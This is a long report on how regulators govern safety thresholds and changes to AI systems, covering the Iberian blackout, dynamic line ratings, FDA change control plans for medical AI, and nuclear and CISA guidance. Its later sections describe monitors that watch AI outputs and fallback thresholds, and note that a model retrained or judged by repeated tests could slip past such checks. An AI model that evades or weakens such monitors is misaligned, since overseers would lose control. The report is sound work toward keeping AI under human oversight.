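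The panel could not explain every trip. In passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), it reports that owners said they could not explain trips before the blackout because they lacked fault recordings. Clocks at different sites were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the exact order of events, and some trips may be missing from the list. Rooftop solar was even harder to reconstruct because local grid companies could not see the actual output of generators below 1 MW.

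### The dispute over blame

Red Eléctrica mainly blamed the generators. It said that large conventional plants failed to absorb the reactive power they were supposed to, and that wind and solar plants then disconnected when they should have stayed connected. It also pointed out that its proposed update to one set of voltage rules had been awaiting approval since 2021.

Two of Spain's largest generating companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a review by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) states that it gives no opinion on blame, but its emphasis favours the companies that funded it. It treats overvoltage disconnections during normal operation as symptoms of poor voltage control across the grid. Unusually few large plants able to control voltage were running that day, and grid staff had made more than a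 hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning.

The government's committee criticised both sides. It found signs of early trips and concluded that the system had too little capacity to control voltage, so any loss of renewable generation could push it closer to a chain reaction.

The expert panel likewise found no single cause. It reported that several large generators had met their reactive power targets less than 75 per cent of the time, and that Red Eléctrica's manual switching had been too slow. The panel's simulations are the best evidence on whether reactive power or relay settings were the more basic problem, and they showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Better relay settings would have prevented some of the early trips, but the published accounts do not show that they alone would have stopped the cascade.

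### What the panel recommended

The panel wants grid operators to check that the protection settings on generators, and on the equipment that connects them, fit the grid's needs. It also recommends investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. The railway transformers gave only about 90 minutes' warning on the day, but EPRI reports that overvoltage had also disconnected generators and customers in earlier years, so there would have been many earlier cases to investigate. New small solar systems should also have to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.

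Another recommendation is for Spain to keep its grid below 420 kV, as most of Europe does, which would create margin without changing any relays. Even a plant that disconnected at 435 kV would then have a 15 kV margin. This only works if the grid stays within its limit. An investigation published by ENTSO-E (2026) found that North Macedonia's grid ran above its 420 kV limit on 18 May 2025. All the transformers between the country's 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped, and the country lost power.

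The recommendations for Spain are voluntary, and monitoring them was outside the panel's remit.

### Who may change a setting

The European Union's grid connection rules of 2016 already restrict changes to protection settings. For new plants above a certain size, typically 1 MW, the owner and the grid operator must agree on a change before the owner makes it. This resembles prior approval by a regulator, except that a grid company gives the approval and the rules do not require a safety case.

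Grid operators can also tell owners to change their settings. *Content of Settings*, instructions from Greece's distribution grid operator, HEDNO, requires owners to adjust relays that would disconnect a plant sooner, or for a smaller deviation, than its table allows. The table includes a half-second delay for overvoltage trips, whereas the relay near Granada apparently had no delay.

North America relies on mandatory reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and, in the United States, approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators* (2026), known as PRC-024, does not require owners to install voltage or frequency protection, but owners who install it must keep its settings outside a "no-trip zone". For example, the relay must wait at least a second before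 tripping at 110 per cent of normal voltage, and may trip immediately only at 120 per cent.

An American owner can choose any setting outside the zone without asking permission. Grid planners may request the settings, and the owner must then report later changes within 60 days. An owner whose equipment cannot meet the standard must document the reason and tell the planners. These rules do not require a safety case or approval of each change.

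PRC-029, which FERC approved in July 2025, covers solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms, which connect to the grid through electronic inverters. It requires these plants to keep running through specified disturbances, because correct relay settings alone do not ensure this. In 2016, a wildfire in California caused short circuits on power lines, and the grid lost about 1,200 MW of solar generation even though the line protection had worked normally. Software in many of the inverters had misread the frequency.

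Common limits suit this hazard better than separate safety cases. A safety case for the Granada transformer might have correctly shown that a trip at 242.5 kV protected it. But reviewers would also have needed to know how the trip would affect the voltage at hundreds of other plants, and how those plants would respond.

The proposed rule applies only to changes, so it would also have missed a relay that was set incorrectly at installation. It could then delay correcting that setting. If AI helped run the grid, and correcting the relays at 1,000 plants required a five-day review for each plant, one reviewer would need about 23 years. A regulator could avoid this by publishing the required settings and letting owners adopt them without individual reviews, as long as someone checked the results.

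### Line ratings that change every hour

A relay setting may stay the same for years, while the current a line can safely carry can change with the weather. FERC's Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires American grid companies to use line ratings adjusted for air temperature when they sell short-term access to their lines. They must calculate these ratings for each hour of the next ten days and update them at least hourly. For a grid with 1,000 lines, that is 240,000 values an hour. The order set a deadline of July 2025, though FERC has given some grid operators longer.

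Engineers calculate a rating by balancing the heat that the current produces against the heat that the line loses to the air. Heating grows with the square of the current, and cooling grows roughly with the temperature difference between the line and the air. If sunshine and changes in wind are ignored, the rating is therefore proportional to the square root of that difference. Suppose a line may safely reach 75°C and can carry 1,000 amps when the air is at 40°C. At 20°C, it can carry:

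1,000 × √((75 − 20) / (75 − 40)) ≈ 1,254 amps

At freezing point, the same formula gives about 1,464 amps.

Nobody could review 240,000 values an hour, but reviewers can check temperature-based ratings in advance. Order 881 lets companies work in temperature steps of up to 5°F. A range from −20 to 120°F contains 28 such steps, so separate day and night values would give each line a table of 56 ratings. A reviewer could check the whole table once, and the software would then set the limit each hour just by looking up the right entry.

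FERC does not require even that review before each table comes into use. Instead, grid companies must make their ratings and methods available to others, including independent market monitors. This is looser than the NRC's approval of methods for reactors, because FERC does not approve every company's detailed calculation.

A reviewer would still need to check how the changing rating interacts with fixed protection settings. If a relay disconnected the example line at 1,500 amps, the margin would be 500 amps at 40°C but only 36 amps at 0°C. Another NERC standard generally requires relays to allow at least 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating. If the winter rating were 1,464 amps, the relay would have to allow at least about 2,196 amps.

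### Where AI comes in

Dynamic ratings that include wind are harder to review in advance, because the software has to combine wind speed and direction with temperature along the whole line. GE Vernova's machine-learning product, mentioned earlier, is a documented commercial use of AI for this purpose. For relay settings, the documented work is still mainly research, such as the reinforcement learning system that searches for extreme fault currents. The summary on ENTSO-E's investigation page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), does not list any AI system among the causes of the Iberian blackout.

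If a wind forecast is wrong, a line could overheat even though its current stays within the displayed limit. Suppose an AI model forecasts enough wind to raise the example line's 20°C rating by 20 per cent, to 1,505 amps, and the wind then drops. At that current, the line would produce 1.44 times as much heat as it can lose at its maximum temperature of 75°C. By the same rough formula, it would eventually reach about 99°C and sag closer to the ground. Heating takes minutes, so staff would have some time to reduce the current if they knew the wind had dropped.

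The grid company could keep the reviewed temperature table as a fallback and let the model set higher ratings only when wind sensors confirmed the forecast. It could also cap the increase at, say, 10 per cent. A reviewer could test the table, the sensors and the cap without predicting every rating the model might set, and the cap would apply even after the supplier retrained the model. In the example, a sudden loss of wind at the capped rating would heat the line to about 87°C, so a reviewer would still have to decide how long the line could safely stay that hot.

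## How medical AI gets permission for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to medical devices that contain AI, much as a reviewer who approves a cap on a power line's rating agrees to ratings that nobody has calculated yet. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can describe these changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA agrees to them, the manufacturer can make them later without applying again. This is the best-developed kind of pre-approved change plan, and it can cover retraining a model and resetting its decision threshold.

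### Why the FDA created the plans

Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits equipment that its maker redesigns every few years. But the maker of an AI model can improve it whenever new data arrive, and a model that isn't updated may get worse as patients, scanners and treatments change.

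*Data over dialogue*, a 2025 paper on AI in medicine, discusses "the update problem", which is whether a regulator should authorise only the version of an algorithm it examined or also later versions. Regulators have mostly authorised only the version they examined. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, described AI devices on the American market as "locked", meaning that they could not change over time. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and manufacturers still generally lock them.

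If the makers of 1,500 devices retrained them four times a year and applied for authorisation each time, the FDA would receive 6,000 applications a year. It authorised about 265 AI devices a year from 2023 to 2025. The FDA would need far more reviewers, or patients would have to wait for better models. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns of such bottlenecks.

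China has kept closer to case-by-case review. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that a manufacturer there must make a new submission if retraining on new data changes a device's performance by a statistically significant amount. The rule catches losses in performance but also delays improvements, and it has the same weakness with small tests as the criterion Lee and colleagues proposed for updates.

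The FDA first suggested predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants to skip later applications must have an authorised plan and follow it.

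### The three parts of a plan

The first part describes the planned modifications. The FDA recommends that it include only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. These might include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from more models of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also explains how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

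The second part, the modification protocol, is the procedure for making, testing and releasing each change. It has four components:

- how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the correct diagnosis for each case, and keep test data away from the people developing the model;
- what will prompt retraining, and which parts of the model may change;
- which performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks will apply;
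- how the manufacturer will release the update, inform users and monitor the results.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with each change to the device with none, and discusses the benefits and risks. It then explains how the tests control those risks, how one change might affect another, and what effect all the changes would have together. This part comes closest to the argument in a safety case, because it connects the test results to the claim that the changed device will be safe.

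For the hypothetical pressure vessel, a plan could let the supplier retrain the AI optimiser every month, provided the 87 bar limiter stayed in place and each version passed a fixed set of simulated upsets. Reviewers would examine the plan once instead of spending two days a week on new versions.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan may not change a device's intended use. It should generally not change the "indications for use" either, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA allows some exceptions, such as using the device with an additional component. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but advises manufacturers to set boundaries on those updates. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the 2025 guidance is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

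The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, each of which already has an authorised plan.

| Device | Change | New application? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Works with two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specification | No |
| Skin lesion software | Uses images from a thermal camera, which the plan does not mention | Yes |
| Skin lesion software | Gives results directly to patients instead of to a doctor | Yes |
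| Intensive care monitor | Predicts in advance that a patient will become unstable, as well as detecting it at onset | Yes |
| Ventilator software | Retrained as planned, but checked against a different reference standard from the one agreed | Yes |

In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change and the manufacturer had a practical reason for departing from the protocol, but it still lost the right to proceed without the FDA. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside its plan is generally selling an "adulterated" and "misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the product or go to court.

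The manufacturer assesses a change outside the plan under the ordinary rules. The change may need a new application, or only an internal record if it is minor. The manufacturer judges what is minor, as Boeing did with MCAS.

If a planned change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the change out of the device. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. It cannot simply lower the pass mark, because most changes to a plan need a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) points out. EDF and ONR used a similar safeguard at Hunterston B, where they agreed in advance what would happen if an inspection found more than 13 newly cracked bricks.

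### Resetting a decision threshold

Suppose a program gives each chest X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for signs of a lung disease, and alerts a doctor if the score is 0.50 or higher. After the manufacturer retrains the model, an X-ray that used to score 0.50 might score 0.42. If the threshold stayed at 0.50, the program would no longer alert a doctor about that X-ray.

The manufacturer tries four thresholds on its tuning data, which it uses to adjust the model. These data cover 200 ill patients and 1,800 healthy ones. For each threshold, the manufacturer measures sensitivity, the share of ill patients the program flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag.

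| Threshold | Ill patients caught | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 164 | 36 | 90 | 82% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 176 | 24 | 144 | 88% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 184 | 16 | 216 | 92% | 88% |
| 0.30 | 190 | 10 | 360 | 95% | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 catches eight more ill patients and adds 72 false alarms, or nine for each extra patient. Lowering it further to 0.30 catches only six more and adds 144 false alarms, or 24 for each. Nine false alarms per extra patient may be acceptable if the next step is a second scan, but may not be if it is surgery.

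The plan that the FDA and the manufacturer agreed on in advance requires both sensitivity and specificity to be at least 85 per cent, which rules out thresholds of 0.60 and 0.30. The manufacturer can choose either of the other two thresholds, and it picks 0.40.

The program must then pass a test on a locked dataset, which nobody has used to train the model or choose the threshold. The set has 400 ill patients and 3,600 healthy ones. The program catches 364 of the ill patients, or 91 per cent, and raises 468 false alarms, for a specificity of 87 per cent. Both percentages are slightly lower than before, which is normal because the manufacturer chose a threshold that did well on the tuning data.

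To account for chance in which patients were tested, the plan also requires the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for each measure to exceed that measure's minimum. The lower ends are about 88 per cent for sensitivity and 86 per cent for specificity, so the update passes. If the test set had only 100 ill patients and the model caught 91 of them, the lower end for sensitivity would be about 84 per cent and the same model would fail.

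If the program had instead raised 576 false alarms, its specificity would have been 84 per cent and the old version would have stayed in use. If the manufacturer then tried a slightly higher threshold of 0.45 on the same patients, the program would probably pass, but the manufacturer would be using the test set to choose the threshold, so the result would no longer be an independent check.

These minimum values limit a decision threshold in roughly the way the 95 bar analytical limit restricts the vessel's trip setting. They depend on a judgement about acceptable errors rather than on the strength of steel, so the regulator has to agree to them before anyone knows which values would suit the new model.

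They also depend on who the patients are. In the tuning data, one patient in ten was ill, and the threshold of 0.40 caught 184 cases and raised 216 false alarms. If a clinic screened 2,000 people of whom only 20 were ill, the program would catch about 18 of them and raise about 238 false alarms. The sensitivity and specificity would be the same, but doctors would face about 13 false alarms for every case caught. This is a good reason not to let a plan extend a device to a new population.

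### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's 2026 report on the study, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

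*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent). Fifteen of those 28 were radiology devices, which is hard to reconcile with *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*. That review found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for all other years.

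The public records may be part of the problem. For nine of the 34 devices, the radiology reviewers found that the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and they had to resolve the differences by hand. The lower estimate seems more likely, since 34 is about 4 per cent of the 870 radiology devices on the FDA's list, though many of those devices predate the plans.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and think manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to know what it will want to change before it sells the device. Interest seems to be growing, at least in radiology, where most of the plans date from 2025.

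### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is an AI program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised a plan for future changes along with the original device, and the developer later retrained the model under that plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for this update. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. The developer also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

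Keeping the original targets prevents overall performance from slipping below the level the FDA accepted. The check on patient groups is weaker over many updates, because performance for a group could drop slightly each time if the developer compares each version only with the one before.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* shows how a developer may decide what to retest. The study followed a breast screening program that its developer updated while radiologists were using it. The program went through full accuracy testing again after changes to the model's architecture, but the researchers considered another test redundant after corrections to coding errors. Although skipping the test saves work, coding corrections can also alter results, and running the new version on a fixed set of old images would have been an easy way to check.

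Radiologists could also press a button to agree or disagree with the program's output. The researchers rightly treated these responses as only a preliminary measure, because a radiologist who has just seen the program's answer may be more inclined to agree with it. Stein gives the same warning about safety reviewers.

### Criticisms and replies

A locked test set collected in 2025 may poorly represent a hospital's patients and scanners in 2030, so a device could keep passing a test that no longer reflects the conditions it is used in. The FDA says a manufacturer should explain in the plan how newer data will supplement or replace the old. New data make it harder to compare results over time, but the manufacturer can solve this by also running the original version of the device on the new test set.

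Repeated testing also makes a test set less reliable, because developers learn something about it from every result. Even with fresh data each time, repeated attempts make it more likely that an inadequate model will pass. If an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and a manufacturer tests ten such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias from repeated use of test data, but sets no limit on the number of attempts. The duty to record failures helps if an inspector checks how many failures came before a pass.

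A newer problem is that a manufacturer could use a language model to judge which version of a device is better. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA has set no validation thresholds for models used this way, and proposes that manufacturers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any update a model selects. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, and it is seeking comments on how to evaluate and monitor them.

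Many small changes can add up to a large one, as they could with the vessel's optimiser. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to test each new version against both the original and the most recent one. In its example of the intensive care monitor, the manufacturer may reduce false alarms only if sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's. If the original sensitivity was 90 per cent and the margin two points, sensitivity could not fall below 88 per cent, however many updates the manufacturer made.

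This works well for whatever the manufacturer measures, but a slow decline in performance for an unmeasured group of patients could still go unnoticed. The manufacturer also writes its assessment of cumulative impact before making any of the changes. When it later applies for something outside the plan, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made but does not intend to review their adequacy again. Reports of harm are a weak backstop because, as *AEGIS* points out, no one has to report gradual degradation to the FDA's database.

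The law limits how far unreviewed changes can spread between products. Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

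The public sees little of this. Dabek and colleagues searched public documents for four elements of each plan: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. They found all four for 72 per cent of plans, but an element can be present without much detail. The radiology reviewers scored public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8, with an average of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how much drift would prompt retraining.

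The FDA sees details that manufacturers can withhold from the public as trade secrets, so a plan may have a trigger even if its public summary doesn't mention one. But a hospital cannot hold a manufacturer to a minimum sensitivity that the hospital hasn't seen. The FDA already recommends that public summaries include the performance requirements for an update, and the radiology reviewers want standardised reporting to become a condition of authorisation. Publishing the performance requirements would reveal little about how a model works, and would let hospitals check whether an updated model still met them on their own patients.

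Other regulators are adopting the idea. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a September 2026 article by the insurer Medmarc, reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued final guidance that covers all kinds of software and again assumes that the intended use stays the same. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance.

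## What current rules require of AI in critical infrastructure

Most of what officials have published about AI in critical infrastructure is advice. The binding rules are either older ones that cover all equipment, with or without AI, or the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for infrastructure start in December 2027. No regulator is known to offer power stations, electricity grids or water works anything like the FDA's plans for retraining medical AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than the country can guard against the risks.

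### The joint position of three nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have examined the problem most closely. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They describe the paper as neither requirements nor guidance, and one country's acceptance of an AI system does not commit the other two.

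The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how autonomous the AI is. A tool that recommends a trip setpoint could do great harm if wrong, but engineers have time to check its answer, so the regulators want that check to be robust. A system that adjusts protection by itself could do as much harm and leaves little time for checking, so either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to make up for its failures.

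AI with no obvious safety role can still make a protection system act more often than it should. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance records for a reactor's turbine, which leads the plant to do less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and some of those trips shut down the reactor, so its protection system has to act more often. The optimiser on the hypothetical pressure vessel caused the same problem.

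The regulators also expect operators to keep some AI systems consistent with a "pre-determined change control and notification process". This sounds like the FDA's plans, but the paper doesn't explain what the process should contain or who would approve it.

### Failure rates that nobody can calculate

A safety case for a trip normally includes a figure for how often the trip fails, such as once in 100 demands for the vessel. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said in 2024 that no method existed to calculate such a figure for an AI component. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR, the British safety consultancy Adelard similarly considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to achieve the reliability of conventional software.

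AI is difficult to check partly because it often has no complete specification. Engineers can check a conventional program against a document that sets out what it should do with every input. They use AI mostly where nobody can write that document, so they rely on training data instead. A test drawn from the same data will miss anything the data leaves out.

Testing also establishes less about an AI model than about ordinary software. If a conventional trip works at 92 and 94 bar, an engineer who has read the program can usually be confident that it works at 93. An AI model may work at two neighbouring points and fail between them, so its developers cannot safely assume that it works at points they haven't tested.

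The number of tests needed is a further obstacle. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a device fails no more than once in 100 demands, an engineer needs about 300 tests without a failure. To show that it fails no more than once in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000. Adelard points out that a person often has to decide the right answer for each AI test case. At five minutes a case, 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, and the result would apply only to the version and mix of conditions tested.

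Many models produce a confidence score with each output, but Adelard advises against treating these scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. For example, an alarm that goes off at a score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance of a fault.

The objection still applies even though AI has improved quickly since 2024. A better model may well fail less often, but the reviewer still needs to know how often it fails on the rare faults of a particular plant, and there may be only a few recorded examples of those faults.

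### Building a case without the number

Adelard describes three arguments that an operator could make instead:

- The plant stays safe whatever the AI does.
- Other equipment, or people, will catch the AI's mistakes before they cause harm.
- The AI removes more risk than it adds.

The joint paper illustrates the last argument with nuclear workers who handle some hazardous material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. An AI-controlled machine could do the work instead, and the small risk that it would damage the box might be negligible compared with the reduction in the workers' radiation dose.

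For the pressure vessel, it would be safest to give the AI no credit in the calculation. With the optimiser capped at 87 bar, the plant needs the trip 0.2 times a year and has 0.002 accidents a year. Suppose the operator adds an AI model that spots upsets early, and a trial suggests it prevents nine in ten demands on the trip. If that figure were reliable, the accident rate would fall to 0.0002 a year, but a reviewer who cannot verify it should leave the rate at 0.002. The model may still be worth installing, but the operator could not use it to justify running the vessel hotter.

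Even the first argument is incomplete by itself. Adelard remarks that if every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be safe in the AI's place. In Britain, the operator must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, so it would also need to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional alternative.

Adelard assumes throughout that the model does not learn while in service. If it did, the operator would have to show that every possible change to the model was safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), also by Adelard, made the same assumption five years earlier. Under this assumption, a fixed model can still recalculate a line rating every hour as the weather changes, but it cannot change its method of calculation in response to new data.

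The proposed rule would also allow some independent action. In what Adelard calls "limited control", an AI system may change a setting up to a fixed limit without asking anyone, while staff watch and can overrule it. Adelard recommends working out how to assure systems up to this level before attempting fully autonomous ones. The proposed rule would allow limited control of an ordinary setting, such as the vessel's feed rate, with the critical threshold as the fixed limit. It would not allow the AI to make even a small change to the trip setpoint itself.

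Keeping a person in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Adelard warns that the person may serve as a "liability sink", someone who takes responsibility for mistakes they had no realistic way of spotting. It also thinks staff need to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. That conflicts with one common reason for buying AI, which is to manage with fewer or less experienced staff.

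### Monitors that limit what an AI can do

Because nobody can guarantee how the AI itself will behave, much of Adelard's design depends on monitors, which are separate systems that watch the AI and intervene when something goes wrong. Adelard describes three kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example on the vessel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The AI's inputs | Feedstock and temperature are within the tested range | Unfamiliar conditions can be hard to define |
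| Health | The AI's internal state | The optimiser's confidence in its own forecast | It usually depends on the model it is checking |
| Behaviour | The AI's outputs | A limiter blocks any request that would exceed 87 bar | A tight limit loses some of the benefit |

The behaviour monitor is the most useful for a safety case because it can be a simple device that engineers test in the usual way. Adelard is more doubtful about monitors designed to recognise unfamiliar data. Research on them continues, but Adelard advises operators not to rely on them heavily.

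A behaviour monitor that limits each setting separately can still allow an unsafe combination. Suppose the optimiser may set the vessel's temperature anywhere from 140 to 150°C and the feed anywhere from 8 to 10 tonnes an hour. At the lowest settings, the pressure is 81 bar. Raising either setting to its maximum gives a safe 85 bar, but raising both gives 89 bar, which is above the cap. Adelard therefore requires proof that all combinations of settings are safe. In this example, it would be simpler to monitor the pressure.

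The monitor also has to act early enough. If pressure rises by 0.1 bar a second and the feed valve takes five seconds to close, the limiter must act at 86.5 bar to keep the vessel below 87 bar. This is a trip setpoint calculation on a smaller scale. The accident rate in the safety case depends on the 87 bar cap, so the limiter's setting is also a critical threshold. A manager would need a review to raise it to 88 bar.

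Operators also need a plan for what happens after the monitor steps in. A conventional backup may not exist, because operators tend to use AI for tasks that conventional software cannot do. Adelard therefore expects that a person will usually have to take over. For the vessel, this works if staff can return to the old, cooler settings in time, but it works less well if they have not run the plant by hand for years.

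### Why a fixed threshold is not enough

Suppose the plant has an AI alarm that goes off when a model's score reaches 0.8. The supplier retrains the model without changing the threshold. Engineers test both versions on 100 known faults and 1,000 normal events.

| Version | Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.8 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| After retraining | 0.8 | 88 | 12 | 9 |
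| After retraining | 0.7 | 95 | 5 | 15 |

The retrained model is better than the old one because, at a threshold of 0.7, it catches as many faults with fewer false alarms. But it scores everything slightly lower, so at the old threshold it misses more than twice as many faults. If the plant has four faults a year and every missed fault leads to a demand on the trip, demands rise from 0.2 to 0.48 a year and accidents rise from 0.002 to 0.0048 a year, more than double the operator's target.

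A rule that covered only the threshold number would let the harmful change through and delay the correction to 0.7. The proposed rule avoids this if the alarm can shut off the feed by itself, because the rule then covers retraining too. If the alarm only calls a member of staff, retraining arguably falls outside the rule, although it has the same effect on the accident rate.

A small test could miss a loss like this, as it could with the optimiser's updates, but testing both versions on the same faults makes a real difference easier to detect.

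Performance can fall even when the model, the threshold and the software stay the same. Suppose the model catches 98 per cent of bearing faults and 70 per cent of seal faults. If 90 faults in 100 involve bearings and the other 10 involve seals, it catches about 95 per cent overall. If a new feedstock then wears out the seals and raises their share of faults to 40 in 100, it catches only about 87 per cent.

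Configuration control means tracking every version of everything that affects a system. Adelard's section on it says the operator should control the training data, test data, algorithm and training process as well as the finished model. Even the order in which a model receives its training data can significantly alter the result. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects only one part of the program and retest only that part. After a change to anything used to train an AI model, they will probably have to validate the whole model again.

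A review of an AI alarm therefore has to cover at least four things besides the threshold.

| Subject of the review | What the approval should record | A change that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact trained model and how the supplier produced it | Any retraining, even on the same data |
| Data | The training and test sets, including rare faults and failed sensors | The supplier adds or removes data |
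| Monitor | What it measures, when it acts and what happens next | The limiter moves from 86.5 to 87 bar |
| Operating conditions | The range of conditions and how common each one is | New feedstock, or a sensor that has drifted |

Operating conditions will be the hardest of these to manage. A supplier knows when it has retrained a model, but no comparable event marks the point when the seals start to wear faster. The operator would have to keep comparing recent faults with those in the test set and agree in advance how large a difference would require a new review.

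Adelard suggests that AI may be practical only in systems that will need very few updates. That would exclude an optimiser that its supplier retrains every month, unless a monitor kept the system safe regardless of the details of each version.

### How existing nuclear rules would apply

Adelard's report is research and doesn't bind ONR or any operator. The British site licence is binding, and its conditions on safety cases and modifications apply to an AI system as they did to the cracked bricks at Hunterston B. Britain's established policy for justifying computer-based safety systems requires the developer to show excellence at every stage of production and a separate, independent assessment of whether the system is fit for its purpose. That assessment is close to the independent review in the proposed rule.

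AI makes both parts harder. Good practice in AI development changes so fast that a developer cannot easily show it was followed. An independent assessor can examine the surrounding software in the normal way, but can do little with the trained model except test it from the outside. So Britain already has the legal framework to review an AI system that affects nuclear safety, but lacks some of the evidence the review would need. One of Adelard's eleven research recommendations is to find out how to manage the risks when an AI system changes over time.

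### Guidance from CISA and its partners

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published guidance for operators of every kind of critical infrastructure. The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control.

One proposal for passive AI is to put its recommendations through the operator's existing change management process. This is sensible because an engineer who wants to raise a setpoint should face the same checks whether the idea came from a colleague or a model. But the protection depends on how good the existing process is. Federal law requires one at American chemical plants, and reactor operators must screen the change under NRC rules. In an industry without such a law, the process could consist of one manager's signature.

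The agencies urge more caution with active AI, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Where AI updates the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person the chance to intervene. At a water works, for example, an AI system might adjust the chlorine dose between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre. If it calculated a higher dose, or if two sensors gave conflicting readings, the dose would stay unchanged until a member of staff had reviewed it.

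They also want operators to set thresholds for switching from the AI back to conventional control, for instance when its performance drops too low. Such a threshold should have as much protection as a trip setpoint, because if the AI at the water works keeps falling below it, the easiest way to keep the AI running is to lower the threshold. The guidance leaves that decision with the operator.

The agencies advise operators to log the AI's decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff and other machines. Operators should also negotiate the right to switch off AI features, and suppliers should tell them about any sign that the AI could give bad advice or act wrongly. The agencies do not specifically list notice of retraining among these contract demands, but operators should ask for it, because otherwise they may not know that there is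 anything to review.

All of this is voluntary, and the agencies state that their guidance does not override any existing legal duty. The guidance also does not require a safety case.

### What NIST and Ofgem are preparing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning more detailed guidance. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a version of NIST's existing voluntary AI risk management framework for critical infrastructure, which NIST calls a profile. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements for AI systems to suppliers.

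Several of the planned topics relate to thresholds. One example in the note is a plant monitoring system that checks for conditions outside its "verified regions of validity", which is what Adelard calls an environment monitor. Another is a diagnostic tool with an AI bill of materials, a list of the tool's components that could help a reviewer establish which model and data an approval covers. The note also mentions fail-safe operation and the need for predictable behaviour, but contains nothing on safety cases or on who should approve a change.

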